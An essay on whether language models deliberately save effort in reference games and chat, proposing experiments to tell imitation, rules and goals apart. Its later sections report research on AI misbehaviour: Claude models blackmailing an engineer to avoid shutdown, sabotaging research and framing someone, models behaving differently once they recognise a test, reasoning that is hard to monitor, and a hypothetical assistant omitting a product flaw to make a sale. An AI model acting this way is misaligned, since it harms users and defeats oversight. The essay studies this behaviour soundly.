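In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), the length penalty on a correct answer is smaller when fewer attempts at the problem succeed, so the model can reason longer about hard problems. Li, Ma and colleagues argue in *LEASH* that fixed penalties are hard to tune and don't keep up as a model improves, so they adjust the penalty during training. In *e1* (2025), the user sets a relative level of effort instead of a number of tokens. Even at the highest level, the model used only about 20% of its tokens on the easier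 half of the problems. This setting comes closer than a token count to specifying how much effort is worth, because the model still has to decide how many tokens each problem needs.

### Whose effort model prose saves

Word frequencies in text written for readers offer another kind of evidence. Zipf also noticed that a word's frequency falls steadily with its rank. If the slope of this decline is 1, the 100th most common word is ten times as common as the 1,000th. A steeper slope means that writers use a few very common words more heavily. On one interpretation of Zipf's principle of least effort, this saves the writer the trouble of finding the right word, while a flatter slope helps the reader because the words are more specific.

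*How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model text on this measure. The researchers had Llama 3 rewrite eight collections of human documents without changing the meaning, and added a ninth in which people and ChatGPT had answered the same questions. For the 2,000 most common words, the slope was flatter in the model's text in eight of the nine collections. In one set of forum answers, the slope was 1.06 in the human text and 0.95 in the model's, which means the 100th most common word was nearly 12 times as common as the 1,000th in the human text, but only about 9 times as common in the model's.

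Huang and colleagues conclude that models put saving the reader effort ahead of saving the writer effort, and suggest that RLHF is the reason. This would fit with raters who reward detail and a writer for whom extra words take no effort. But they did not compare models before and after RLHF, so this explanation is untested. The difference between people and the model was also tiny in the only collection that ChatGPT wrote from scratch (slopes of 1.02 and 1.01, respectively). Much of the effect elsewhere may come from the task, since a model asked to rewrite a text has to replace some of the words.

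The slope also measures variety, not length. In several collections the rewritten documents were shorter than the originals, so the result can't explain why chatbots write so much. In all nine collections, the model used a narrower range of rarer words than people did, with fewer specialised terms such as "noncoding", which are often the most precise words available.

It is also doubtful that this kind of variety helps readers. The models replaced "important" with "significant" and "mostly" with "typically", which makes a sentence more formal but no easier to understand. They also used more synonyms for the same idea. Huang and colleagues count this as a benefit to the reader, whereas Hua and Artzi treat new words for the same thing as extra work for the listener. In a reference game, a speaker who called the vase a "pot" and then a "vessel" would score well on Huang and colleagues' measure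 and badly on Hua and Artzi's.

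## What would show that a model aims to save effort

A model may write less because its training favoured short messages, because its prompt sets a budget, or, as the goal account holds, because it weighs the effort of each word against what the word adds. Testing the goal account requires some idea of what it would take for a model to have a goal. Philosophers disagree about this, and some doubt that language models can have goals.

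### Goals that predict and goals inside the model

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it does is a good way to predict what it does. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess program's moves is to assume that it wants to win. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply this view, known as interpretationism, to ChatGPT. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) reports Goldstein and Lederman's definition, under which a system has particular beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them.

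On this view, a speaker aims to save effort if the utility formula, with a single value of λ, predicts its wording across many situations, even if nobody finds λ inside the model. The best argument for the view is that researchers require no more evidence than this when they study people. Kanwal and colleagues concluded from the players' choices alone that players in the zop experiment weighed speed against accuracy. That one assumption predicted what most players would do in all four groups, whereas a list of habits would have needed a separate entry for each group.

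Different goals can lead to the same behaviour. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) contrasts language models with animals. People can guess what a dog wants, and can then work out from its behaviour what it believes. With a language model, they are unsure both what it wants and what it believes. When the trained Gemma called the laundry basket "the container with the handle", it may have given little weight to being understood, or it may have overestimated what the listener knew. An experimenter can vary the situation until these two explanations predict different messages, but some other pair of explanations may still fit equally well.

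Whether such a goal would be a real desire is a separate question. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, describes models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, explains that a quasi-belief is what interpretationists call a belief, and that Chalmers is defining a new term without claiming that it captures real belief. A model could then have a quasi-desire to save words without experiencing any effort.

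Other philosophers want to find the goal inside the model. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* calls this the representationalist approach, on which having a belief or desire involves an internal representation that carries the relevant information. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look for both internal representations and dispositions to act. By this standard, a speaker aims to save effort only if it internally represents both the effort a message takes and its chance of success, and these representations together determine the wording.

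The argument for this stricter standard is that a long enough list of habits can explain any finite set of experiments. Habits are likely to fail in situations that training didn't cover, while a speaker that computes effort and success should cope. But an internal representation isn't enough by itself. A model might represent the price of words because the prompt mentions it, but ignore it when writing. Only a change in behaviour can show that the model uses the information, so both views call for much the same experiments.

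### Doubts about intent

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a model trained only on text can't learn what people mean by it, because text contains expressions but not the speaker's communicative intents. They define meaning as the link between the two. An intent concerns something outside language, such as getting a window opened.

They imagine an octopus that taps an underwater cable between two islands. It learns to predict how one islander answers the other, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk, but when a bear chases the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a similar question, it answered, "You're not going to get away with this!"

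Current chatbots do much better with such questions, though they also learn from more than plain text. The argument applies best to the television-script models, which learned to write "the parade" with no listener who had to find the parade. Bender and Koller accept that a model might learn some meaning if its training data also recorded whether communication worked. Such data could include labels for successful dialogues or records of listeners' eye movements. Vaduguru and colleagues trained their speaker on listeners' choices, and Wright and Suhr trained theirs on where a listener would probably look. The argument therefore doesn't rule out communicative intent in those speakers.

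Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, discuss the related view that a model only passes on what people have written, as a library does. They argue that even new text can inherit its meaning from human text. Names that a model makes up are harder to explain on this view, because no human text uses them for the thing they name. Lederman and Mahowald think that assuming models have beliefs, desires and intentions explains such names more simply. "Bunny red eye", GPT-5.5's name for one particular basket, may be an example, although each of its words has an ordinary meaning.

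Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, say that a chatbot that talks like someone with goals is playing a part. In their example, a model playing twenty questions agrees to think of an object, answers each question consistently, and finally names an object that fits. If the user regenerates the final answer, the model will sometimes name a different object, so it can't have settled on one at the start. A model might likewise shorten its messages because it is playing a considerate speaker, in which case the goal of saving effort would belong to the character and not to the model.

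Shanahan and colleagues concede that the distinction between having an aim and role-playing it starts to look "a little moot" once role-play has real effects. A listener saves just as much time whether the speaker aims to be brief or plays someone who does. They were also writing about models before fine-tuning, which can play many characters. Post-training makes some ways of speaking much more likely than others, however the user starts the conversation.

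Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which reasoning the model had written. If a model's beliefs depend partly on the conversation, its goals may too, so an experimenter who used only one prompt could mistake an effect of that prompt for a goal of the model.

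### People may not calculate either

Comparing models with people assumes that people weigh effort against success, and psychologists disagree about how much they do this in conversation. In 2004, Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod attributed much of the similarity in how conversation partners talk to automatic priming. Hearing a word or construction makes it easier to produce, so two people can come to talk alike without thinking about each other. Clark attributes the similarity to partners working together to be understood with the least joint effort. Jones and colleagues point out that doing this deliberately is demanding, because each partner must track what the other knows, including what the other knows about them.

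Priming is a better explanation of why people reuse words than of why they drop them. Each time a speaker says "the person ice skating that has two arms", all eight words should become easier to say again, including those the speaker will soon drop. Priming also seems to predict that speakers will keep a short label when a new listener arrives, but people go back to longer descriptions. A simple mechanism could still explain this if speakers' memories link a label to the partner who shared it. A new listener would then not remind the speaker of the label, so the speaker would return to a longer description without having to work out what the listener knows.

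Effort can also influence speech without any calculation. *Surprisal Minimisation over Goal-directed Alternatives Predicts Production Choice in Dialogue* (Utting, Giulianelli and Sinclair, 2026) describes a theory that speakers produce common sequences of words almost automatically, as well-practised routines, while unusual wording takes more control. A speaker who says whatever comes most easily would save effort without aiming to.

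Simple mechanisms also produce much of human speech, so finding one in a model isn't enough to show that the model doesn't aim to save effort. A fairer test, for both people and models, is whether they change their wording when the effort or the chance of success changes. Most players in the zop experiment did.

### One choice at four prices

Suppose a speaker wants the listener to find a tangram and can say either "the person ice skating that has two arms" (8 words) or "the ice skater" (3 words). When the figure first comes up, the listener would understand the long message 90% of the time and the short one 50%. After a few rounds, these chances rise to 95% and 90%.

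The utility of a message is its chance of success minus λ for each word. At 0.02 per word, the long message is worth 0.95 − 0.16 = 0.79 in a later round and the short one 0.90 − 0.06 = 0.84, so the short one is better. The same calculation at other prices gives:

| Price per word (λ) | First mention: long / short | Better choice | Later mention: long / short | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
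| 0.10 (dear) | 0.10 / 0.20 | Short | 0.15 / 0.60 | Short |
| 0.02 (ordinary) | 0.74 / 0.44 | Long | 0.79 / 0.84 | Short |
| 0 (free) | 0.90 / 0.50 | Long | 0.95 / 0.90 | Long |
| −0.02 (rewarded) | 1.06 / 0.56 | Long | 1.11 / 0.96 | Long |

The goal account predicts that the speaker makes the better choice in every row. The rule account predicts a long message first and a short one later, whatever the penalty per word. The imitation account predicts the same, as long as the model is reproducing ordinary conversation. All three accounts make the same prediction at the ordinary penalty, which is roughly what most reference games use. The goal account's prediction differs from the other two at the first mention when the penalty is high, and at later mentions when words are free or rewarded.

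The listener's chance of understanding each message matters as much as the penalty for each word. If the listener understood both messages every time, a speaker that was not penalized for words would have no reason to prefer either, and it could keep using the short one without revealing anything about its goals. Extra words must therefore still improve the listener's accuracy in later rounds, which rules out games where accuracy is close to 100%.

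Real speakers are also inconsistent, so an experimenter should look for a gradual shift in how often they choose the short message. Utting and colleagues use a standard rule in which the probability of choosing a message is proportional to exp(α · U), where U is the message's utility and α measures how reliably the speaker picks the better message. If α is 10, a speaker who weighs effort against success will choose the short message at a later mention 99% of the time when the penalty per word is high, 62% when it is ordinary, 38% when there is no penalty and 18% when words earn a reward. Telling 62% from 38% reliably would take roughly 65 independent choices in each condition.

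### Announcing a price

Hua and colleagues ran part of this test when they told off-the-shelf models that every token had a cost. They didn't vary the size of the cost, and they gave their post-trained models only the standard prompt. They suggest that future work explore explicit reasoning about cost and utility.

A fuller version would state the reward for a correct pick and the penalty per word, and vary them. If a correct pick earns 100 points and each word loses 2, λ is 0.02. If a correct pick earns 50 points and each word loses 1, λ is still 0.02, so a speaker that weighs the reward against the penalty should choose the same messages in both cases. A speaker that reacts only to the penalty would write more when it is 1 point per word.

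Smolin and Wilder used this kind of design for decisions under uncertainty. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, such as deciding whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and asked 16 questions about each case. Some asked how likely the disease was. Others asked for a decision and stated the payoffs in one of three equivalent ways:

- Test if the probability of disease is above 20%.
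- A missed case is four times as bad as a needless test.
- Testing is a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

They then estimated a single degree of belief for each case from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered answers correctly in roughly 80–95% of comparisons. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models for which they show decision thresholds, stayed close to the stated thresholds in all three versions. When the decision was a bet, weaker models often acted only at a higher probability.

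The same method could test a speaker. An experimenter could run three versions of a task that deduct points, deduct money or add seconds of delay for each word, then estimate λ from two versions and predict the messages in the third. To get the speaker's own estimate of the chance of success, the experimenter could ask it how likely the listener is to understand each message. Smolin and Wilder found that, for the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined.

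A model could still pass such a test by imitation, because human text also shows people adjusting their length to incentives. People wrote tersely when telegraph offices charged by the word, and students pad essays to reach a minimum length. A model could copy either habit. The point at which another word is no longer worth adding would be harder to copy, because it depends on what the listener already knows.

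A model may also weigh effort against success only because of the prompt's instructions. Capable models follow stated scoring rules, so many would probably pass. That would show that they can make this trade-off, but not that they do so when the prompt doesn't mention a penalty for long messages. Leaving the penalty out of the instructions and showing only the score after each round would be more informative, because the speaker would have to discover that long messages lose points.

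An announced penalty might not work at all for the speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained. Its starting model wasn't trained to follow instructions, so the speaker could fail to respond to a penalty because it doesn't respond to instructions. It would first have to be trained on games with different penalties, with each game's penalty included in its input.

### Changing the partner, the code or the training

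Other changes can separate the accounts without announcing a price:

| Change | Imitation account | Rule account | Goal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new listener takes over | Longer messages, as in human conversation | Still short, because the item has come up before | Longer only if the newcomer missed the earlier rounds |
| The listener seems confused | Longer after phrases such as "which one?" | No change, unless the rule has an exception for failure | Longer if the listener is likely to pick wrongly |
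| A cheap code is available | Ordinary wording | Ordinary wording with fewer words | The code, once the listener understands it |
| Training uses dialogue in which re-mentions grow longer | Longer re-mentions | Longer re-mentions | Longer re-mentions only where the extra words are worth their cost |

A test can add a sentence to the model's input saying that it now has a new listener. The test works best with two kinds of new listener, one who has read the whole conversation and one who has read none of it. A model that has learned to be more explicit with strangers would lengthen its messages for both, while a model that weighs effort against success would lengthen them only for the listener who missed the earlier rounds.

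People have taken this test, at least with naive newcomers, and their descriptions got longer. Hua and colleagues kept the same listener throughout each game, as did Vaduguru and colleagues. Wang and colleagues built artificial pairs by joining rounds from finished games, but these don't provide this test either, because the speakers couldn't adapt to a stranger they didn't know they would be paired with.

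**A confused listener.** Hua and colleagues leave to future work whether a model returns to fuller descriptions when a listener is confused. Jones and colleagues came closest to an answer. With the original prompt, a person's wrong picks had no significant effect on GPT-5's wording, but with the Humanlike prompt, GPT-5 kept significantly more of a description that had worked than of one that had failed. They measured word overlap, which doesn't show whether GPT-5 wrote more after a failure.

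A useful test would make the listener's words disagree with the figures it chooses. The listener could say "got it" every time but keep choosing the wrong figure, or complain of being lost while choosing correctly. If the speaker can see the choices, it would respond to them if it aims to be understood, and to the listener's words if it has learned how people react to complaints. Having the listener simply ask "which one?" won't distinguish imitation from an aim to communicate successfully, since a model can copy the usual response from human dialogue.

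Kanwal and colleagues gave people a short code word, "zop", and most pairs with a reason to use it did so efficiently. In the game that Wang and colleagues ran, GPT-5 let forbidden two-letter tags slip into its messages. These tags are weak evidence that it aimed to save effort, because its messages were otherwise long and it could have shortened them in many easier ways.

A proper test would allow the colour-word code and penalise it less than an ordinary label, even when the code is longer. Suppose colour words carry no penalty and every other word carries a penalty of 0.05. The total penalty is then zero for "red red blue green" and 0.15 for "the ice skater". Once the listener has learned which figure the colours stand for, a speaker that weighs the penalty against success should use the four-word code, while a speaker that has only learned to shorten messages should keep the three-word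 label.

An experimenter could reverse the television pairs so that the longer re-mention is preferred over the shorter one. Frasier's preferred line, for example, would name "the Seattle Christmas parade" in full again. Hua and colleagues trained versions without parts of their method, but none with the pairs reversed.

If the reversed training carried over to the word game as well as the original training did, that would suggest that models learn whichever pattern the pairs contain. However, off-the-shelf models already tend to repeat or lengthen their descriptions, which might make the reversed pattern easier to learn. A more telling test would be to then penalize the model for each word it uses. A model that had learned only the reversed pattern would keep lengthening its re-mentions.

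### Reading and altering a cost signal

Representationalists would also want to look inside the model. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, show how this can work for a goal other than saving effort. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, find its way through mazes given as text. They then trained small classifiers, called probes, to use the model's internal activations to identify what was in each square of the maze.

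The better kind of probe was right about 70% of the time. It usually placed the goal and the model's own position within two squares of their true locations, though its picture of the walls was much vaguer. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the maze the probe reconstructed. Many of the model's mistakes may therefore have come from a wrong picture of the maze rather than a failure to pursue the goal. A vague description could be a similar mistake if the speaker believed the listener would understand it.

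Arghal and colleagues also replaced the model's activations with those from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing activations in a single layer, at positions like those where the probes had worked, had no effect. So a probe can find information in a place where changing it doesn't affect what the model does.

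Researchers could look for an internal signal that represents a penalty for message length. They could give a speaker the same game with several different penalties, train a probe to recognise the penalty from the speaker's activations, and then swap in activations from a game with a different penalty. If the signal represents the penalty, raising it should remove mostly words that add little to the chance of success. In the tangram example, a small increase would remove "that has two arms" in later rounds but leave it in the first. Shorter messages alone would not be enough evidence, because the swap might only have increased a general tendency to be brief.

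A failed search for a separate effort signal inside a model would be hard to interpret. The speaker that Vaduguru and colleagues trained, for example, may have no such signal because its penalty on effort never changed. An interpretationist could still say that the speaker aims to save effort, provided that the formula predicts its messages in new situations, but a representationalist would disagree.

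### Existing measures of goal-directedness

Researchers have also proposed general scores for how strongly a system pursues a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, in which a decision is goal-directed to the extent that we can predict it by assuming that it maximises a particular utility. A mouse that wanders at random through a maze gets the lowest score for wanting cheese, and one that always takes the single best path gets the highest.

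A low score could also mean that an agent has the goal but lacks the ability to reach it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures a model's abilities separately, then measures how fully the model uses them towards a goal it has been given. By this standard, GPT-5.5 was not strongly directed at being concise in the basket game. It stayed wordy when told to be concise, even though it was able to use far fewer words, as it did when given the more explicit prompt.

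Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that any such measure is objective. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good, so searching looks the same as wandering. Likewise, in a reference game where the listener understands everything and extra words carry no penalty, every message is equally good. They also ask how one could tell whether the goal is to eat this piece of cheese, to eat any cheese, or to eat it later. Similarly, a speaker might aim to save words, to save the listener's time or to get a high score.

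Their most relevant objection is that calculating the best choice quickly becomes impractical when agents respond to each other. The best message depends on how the listener will interpret it, which depends on what the listener expects the speaker to say, and so on. An experimenter can avoid much of this problem by making the listener a program that has a fixed chance of understanding each message.

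They conclude that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This is less of a problem for comparing the three accounts, because an account doesn't have to fit perfectly to predict a speaker's messages better than the others.

More than one of these accounts may be true. Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in some of their mazes. The model reached the goal 98.9% of the time, but it picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. Some of those moves would have gone that way by chance, but Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A speaker could likewise weigh effort against success while still tending somewhat to shorten whatever it mentions again. Its wording would then change with the effort required, but less than the formula predicts.

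### Words, surprisal or seconds

All of these tests need a definition of effort. Words are the easiest to count, but they may not be what people mainly try to save. Utting and colleagues took 309 sentences from recorded conversations and cut each one after its main verb. They had GPT-4o write other endings with the same meaning, then checked which version took the least effort by several measures.

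The speaker's own ending had the lowest total surprisal in 53.4% of cases, compared with 16.5% expected by chance, but it had the fewest words in only 28.6%. In comparisons between the speaker's ending and one alternative at a time, lower surprisal again predicted what people had said, while length had no clear effect among endings with the same meaning.

People may still take length into account, because total surprisal usually rises with each word and so already includes part of the effort of a longer message. GPT-4o also had to find several endings that differed from the speaker's, which may have left it with less natural wording. But the result suggests that people favour familiar wording over using fewer words, at least within a single sentence. A speaker model that penalises each word may therefore save a different kind of effort than people do.

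It isn't obvious what would count as effort for a language model. Choosing an unlikely word takes no more computation than choosing a likely one. Each extra token takes computing time, which the developer pays for and the user waits through, but the model's input usually contains no record of the expense or the wait. An experimenter therefore has to introduce a penalty and can decide what to penalize.

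Different penalties can favour different messages. GPT-5.5 used the label "rect picnic", but a person who hasn't seen it before might understand "the rectangular picnic basket" sooner. A speaker penalised for each word should use the two-word label, while one penalised for each second the listener takes should use the longer phrase until the listener knows the label. Vaduguru and colleagues timed their human listeners but trained the speaker only on picks and word counts. If a model used "rect picnic" from the start under both penalties, it would probably have learned to write less whether or not that saves the effort being penalised.

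## Why the answer matters for trusting learned behaviour

Suppose a chatbot helps a caretaker restart a building's boiler. The first time, it writes "close the gas valve, wait five minutes, then hold down the reset button". A month later it writes "do the usual reset", and the caretaker knows what to do. The shorter message works whether the model is imitating people, following a rule or weighing effort against success. But when something changes, each of these explanations predicts a different kind of mistake.

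A model that reproduces human dialogue should cope with changes that are common in human dialogue. If the caretaker writes that a colleague, Sam, is taking over, the model can draw on many examples of people explaining things again to a newcomer. It is more likely to fail in situations that its training data rarely covers. For instance, another AI agent might take over the caretaker's account, under the same name, with access to only the last few messages. Human dialogue, including television scripts, has few examples of a speaker losing a month of memories between two lines without the others noticing.

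A model that has learned to shorten repeated mentions would write "do the usual reset" to Sam too, because the procedure has come up before. Sam might then skip the five-minute wait, which could be dangerous with a boiler. The stakes were lower when the trained Gemma called a laundry basket "the container with the handle", because a confused listener could at worst lose a round of a game.

A model that weighs effort against success would explain the procedure again if it realised what Sam didn't know. It is the most adaptable of the three, but its behaviour depends heavily on what counts as success.

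### Being brief by leaving things out

Vaduguru and colleagues warn that a model recommending a product might persuade someone quickly by withholding important information about it, and so act deceptively. Their speaker had nothing to gain by misleading the listener, because both players in a reference game want the listener to pick the target.

An invented example shows what changes when the two sides want different things. A shopping assistant can say "this one has the best suction" (6 words) or add "but the battery lasts ten minutes" (12 words in all). Each word costs 0.02. Suppose 60% of shoppers buy the vacuum cleaner after the short message and 30% after the long one, while 50% and 90%, respectively, end up with a machine that suits them:

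| What counts as success | Short message | With the battery life | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shopper buys this machine | 0.60 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 | Leave it out |
| The shopper gets a suitable machine | 0.50 − 0.12 = 0.38 | 0.90 − 0.24 = 0.66 | Mention it |

Even without a penalty for length, the assistant whose goal is a sale would leave out the battery life. The main problem here is therefore the definition of success, and the length penalty makes it worse.

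The penalty can also cause trouble by itself. "Wait five minutes" is three words, which carry a penalty of 0.06. If skipping the wait goes wrong one time in fifty, those words raise the chance of success by only 0.02, so a speaker that follows the formula drops them. The formula counts every failure equally, whether the boiler fails to start or the room fills with gas. A developer could give serious failures more weight, but would have to think of them in advance. As Vaduguru and colleagues say, success and cost are only two of the values a model has to trade off.

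A model that imitates salespeople could also withhold information, but it would mostly leave out what salespeople leave out. A model that pursues sales could find omissions that nobody has tried.

### Goals that fit the training by accident

Learned behaviour can go wrong in new conditions through what AI researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The model stays competent but pursues an unintended goal that fit its training as well as the intended goal did.

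The classic example is a 2022 experiment in which Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game where a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging the obstacles skilfully. It had apparently learned to go to the end of the level, which in training had always earned the same reward as going for the coin.

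An agent that competently heads for the wrong place is hard to catch, especially when nobody can see where the coin is. An incompetent agent would have been easier to catch, because it would have fallen into a pit and anyone watching would have noticed.

In the television data, the rules "make later mentions short" and "say as much as the listener needs" likewise favoured the same responses. The obvious remedy is to add conversations in which a later mention should be long, for example because the listener missed the earlier one, since the television pairs included none.

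### Training on the answer or on the reason

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting a much more serious kind of behaviour. The tests put Anthropic's Claude models in fictional dilemmas. In one, a company is about to shut the model down, and the model finds emails about an engineer's affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer cancelled the shutdown. The other two tests gave the model a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of cases across the three tests.

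The obvious fix was to train the model on dilemmas very like the test. The researchers generated thousands of them, kept about 10,000 responses in which the model resisted the temptation, and trained Sonnet 4 on those responses. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%, although every training example showed the right action.

They then generated new responses to such dilemmas with an extra instruction, for example to think carefully about the role of AI and avoid deception, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the model still resisted, but it was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision. Training on these responses cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

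For a third dataset, the researchers moved the dilemma from the model to the user, so the model has no emails to read or shutdown to prevent. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight and asks for advice, and the model gives a thoughtful answer.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
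| Dilemmas like the tests, with the right action | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of dilemmas with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size. The model trained on the advice data also did best overall in a broader automated assessment of misaligned behaviour. By contrast, training on the right actions in test-like dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it improves the test score, which hides the problem, but does little to fix it elsewhere.

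They conclude that teaching the principles behind good behaviour can work better than demonstrating the behaviour. The comparison between 15% and 3% supports this, since the situations were of the same kind and the model resisted in both. But the extra instructions may have improved the responses in other ways, so the reasons might not explain the whole difference.

In the last step of making the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. Training on conversations about ethical dilemmas evidently does little by itself, and the quality of the answers matters a great deal.

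The "reasons" in this experiment are explanations that the model writes for the user. A model could learn to write good explanations without using them to decide what to do. The better results on unfamiliar tests suggest that the training changed more than the explanations, though they don't show how.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on texts about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well, none of them aimed at the blackmail test. With a large set of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models can go through identical alignment fine-tuning and still learn different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they saw beforehand. The fine-tuning examples alone therefore don't determine what a model learns.

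Models with different earlier training could likewise learn different things from the preference pair about the Seattle Christmas parade. A closer equivalent of the advice data would also explain that "the parade" is enough because the audience has just heard the full name, and that a new listener would need it again. None of the experiments on shortening has included such explanations. If they worked, a model trained on them should handle a change of listener better than one trained on the pairs alone.

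### Good behaviour tied to a narrow context

A later assessment from Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

*Teaching Claude Why* gives an example of such a context. In a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so part of its good behaviour seems to have depended on the name. Kutasov and colleagues also blame the original blackmail problem on a narrow context. Most of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, and it didn't carry over well to tasks in which the model acts on its own with software tools. Adding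 descriptions of tools to the training chats helped a little, even though the model never needed the tools.

The television-script models had a milder version of this problem when they learned from the preference pairs alone, because their shortening carried over to the document task but not to the word game.

The effects of training sometimes generalize, though. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. All ten problems already had public benchmarks, so the agents had measurable targets. Researchers can measure whether a listener finds the right tangram,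 but they have no comparable benchmark for whether a chatbot leaves out a step that a new reader needs.

So we can't assume that a habit learned in one setting will or won't extend to another. That depends on what the model learned from the examples, and the three accounts disagree about what it learned.

### Whether testing could be enough

Someone who only wants a reliable chatbot might object that the dispute makes no practical difference, because what a model writes affects users, whatever leads it to write that. If developers test the model with newcomers, confused listeners, long conversations and urgent requests, and it does well every time, they don't need to know whether it has a goal.

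Much of this is right. If two models would write the same messages in every situation that ever arises, the difference between them doesn't matter in practice.

But developers can test only a sample of situations. If a model makes no serious mistake in 1,000 independent trials, the usual estimate, at 95% confidence, is that its true error rate is below about 3 in 1,000. It could still make up to 3,000 serious mistakes in a million uses. The estimate also assumes that the trials resemble real use, so it doesn't cover situations the testers left out, such as an agent taking over the caretaker's account.

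More trials of the same kind wouldn't solve this. Six features of a conversation with four settings each give 4,096 combinations. A program could run them all, but someone still has to choose the six features. Similarly, Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on their blackmail, sabotage and framing tests, but they say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios the tests don't cover.

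A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, says in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in tests it had recognised as tests. A model would also easily recognise a reference game with tangrams, since psychologists have published descriptions of the game for decades.

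Reading the model's written reasoning may not help testers much either, because the model may decide how much to tell a reader without writing out that decision. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

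The three accounts help a tester choose which cases to try. If a model probably imitates, the tester should try situations that people rarely face in conversation. If it seems to follow a rule, the tester should try cases where the rule gives the wrong answer, such as a familiar topic with a new reader. If it seems to weigh effort against success, the tester should look for cases where its measure of success differs from what the user needs, and for rare but serious failures that a few extra words would prevent. A hundred trials chosen this way could be more informative than thousands of ordinary conversations in which all three accounts predict the same behaviour.

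An account can be wrong, and a tester who trusts it too much will look in the wrong places, so it makes sense to keep some of the testing broad.

### Shortening as evidence of felt effort

When a person's answers get shorter towards the end of a long day, a friend may reasonably conclude that the person is tired. A chatbot could produce the same pattern without anything like tiredness, because it learned from text by people who were sometimes tired.

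In a 2023 essay on YFile, the news site of York University in Canada, the philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the gaming problem. They are writing about tests of sentience, the capacity to feel. A system games such a test when it uses human-generated data to mimic the behaviour that people find convincing, whether or not it intends to deceive.

Their main example is LaMDA, a Google language model that told the engineer Blake Lemoine about "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient. From a person, such a statement would be good evidence of fear. But LaMDA's training text contained many descriptions of feelings that readers had found believable, so we could expect it to produce more of them whether or not it felt anything. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* says that a system could show signs of sentience either because it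 is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade us.

The problem also arises with facial expressions. Researchers at Imperial College London built a robotic patient whose face takes on a pained expression when a trainee doctor presses too hard. A person's grimace is good evidence of pain, but the robot's shows only that its program correctly matched an expression to the pressure it sensed.

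A behaviour is evidence for a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a tired person gives short answers 80% of the time and a rested person 20%. The ratio is 4, so a friend who thought there was a 10% chance that someone was tired should raise that to about 31% after hearing a short answer. A model trained to shorten its answers might do so 90% of the time whether or not it feels effort. The ratio is then 1, so a short answer from the model should not change our estimate of whether it feels effort.

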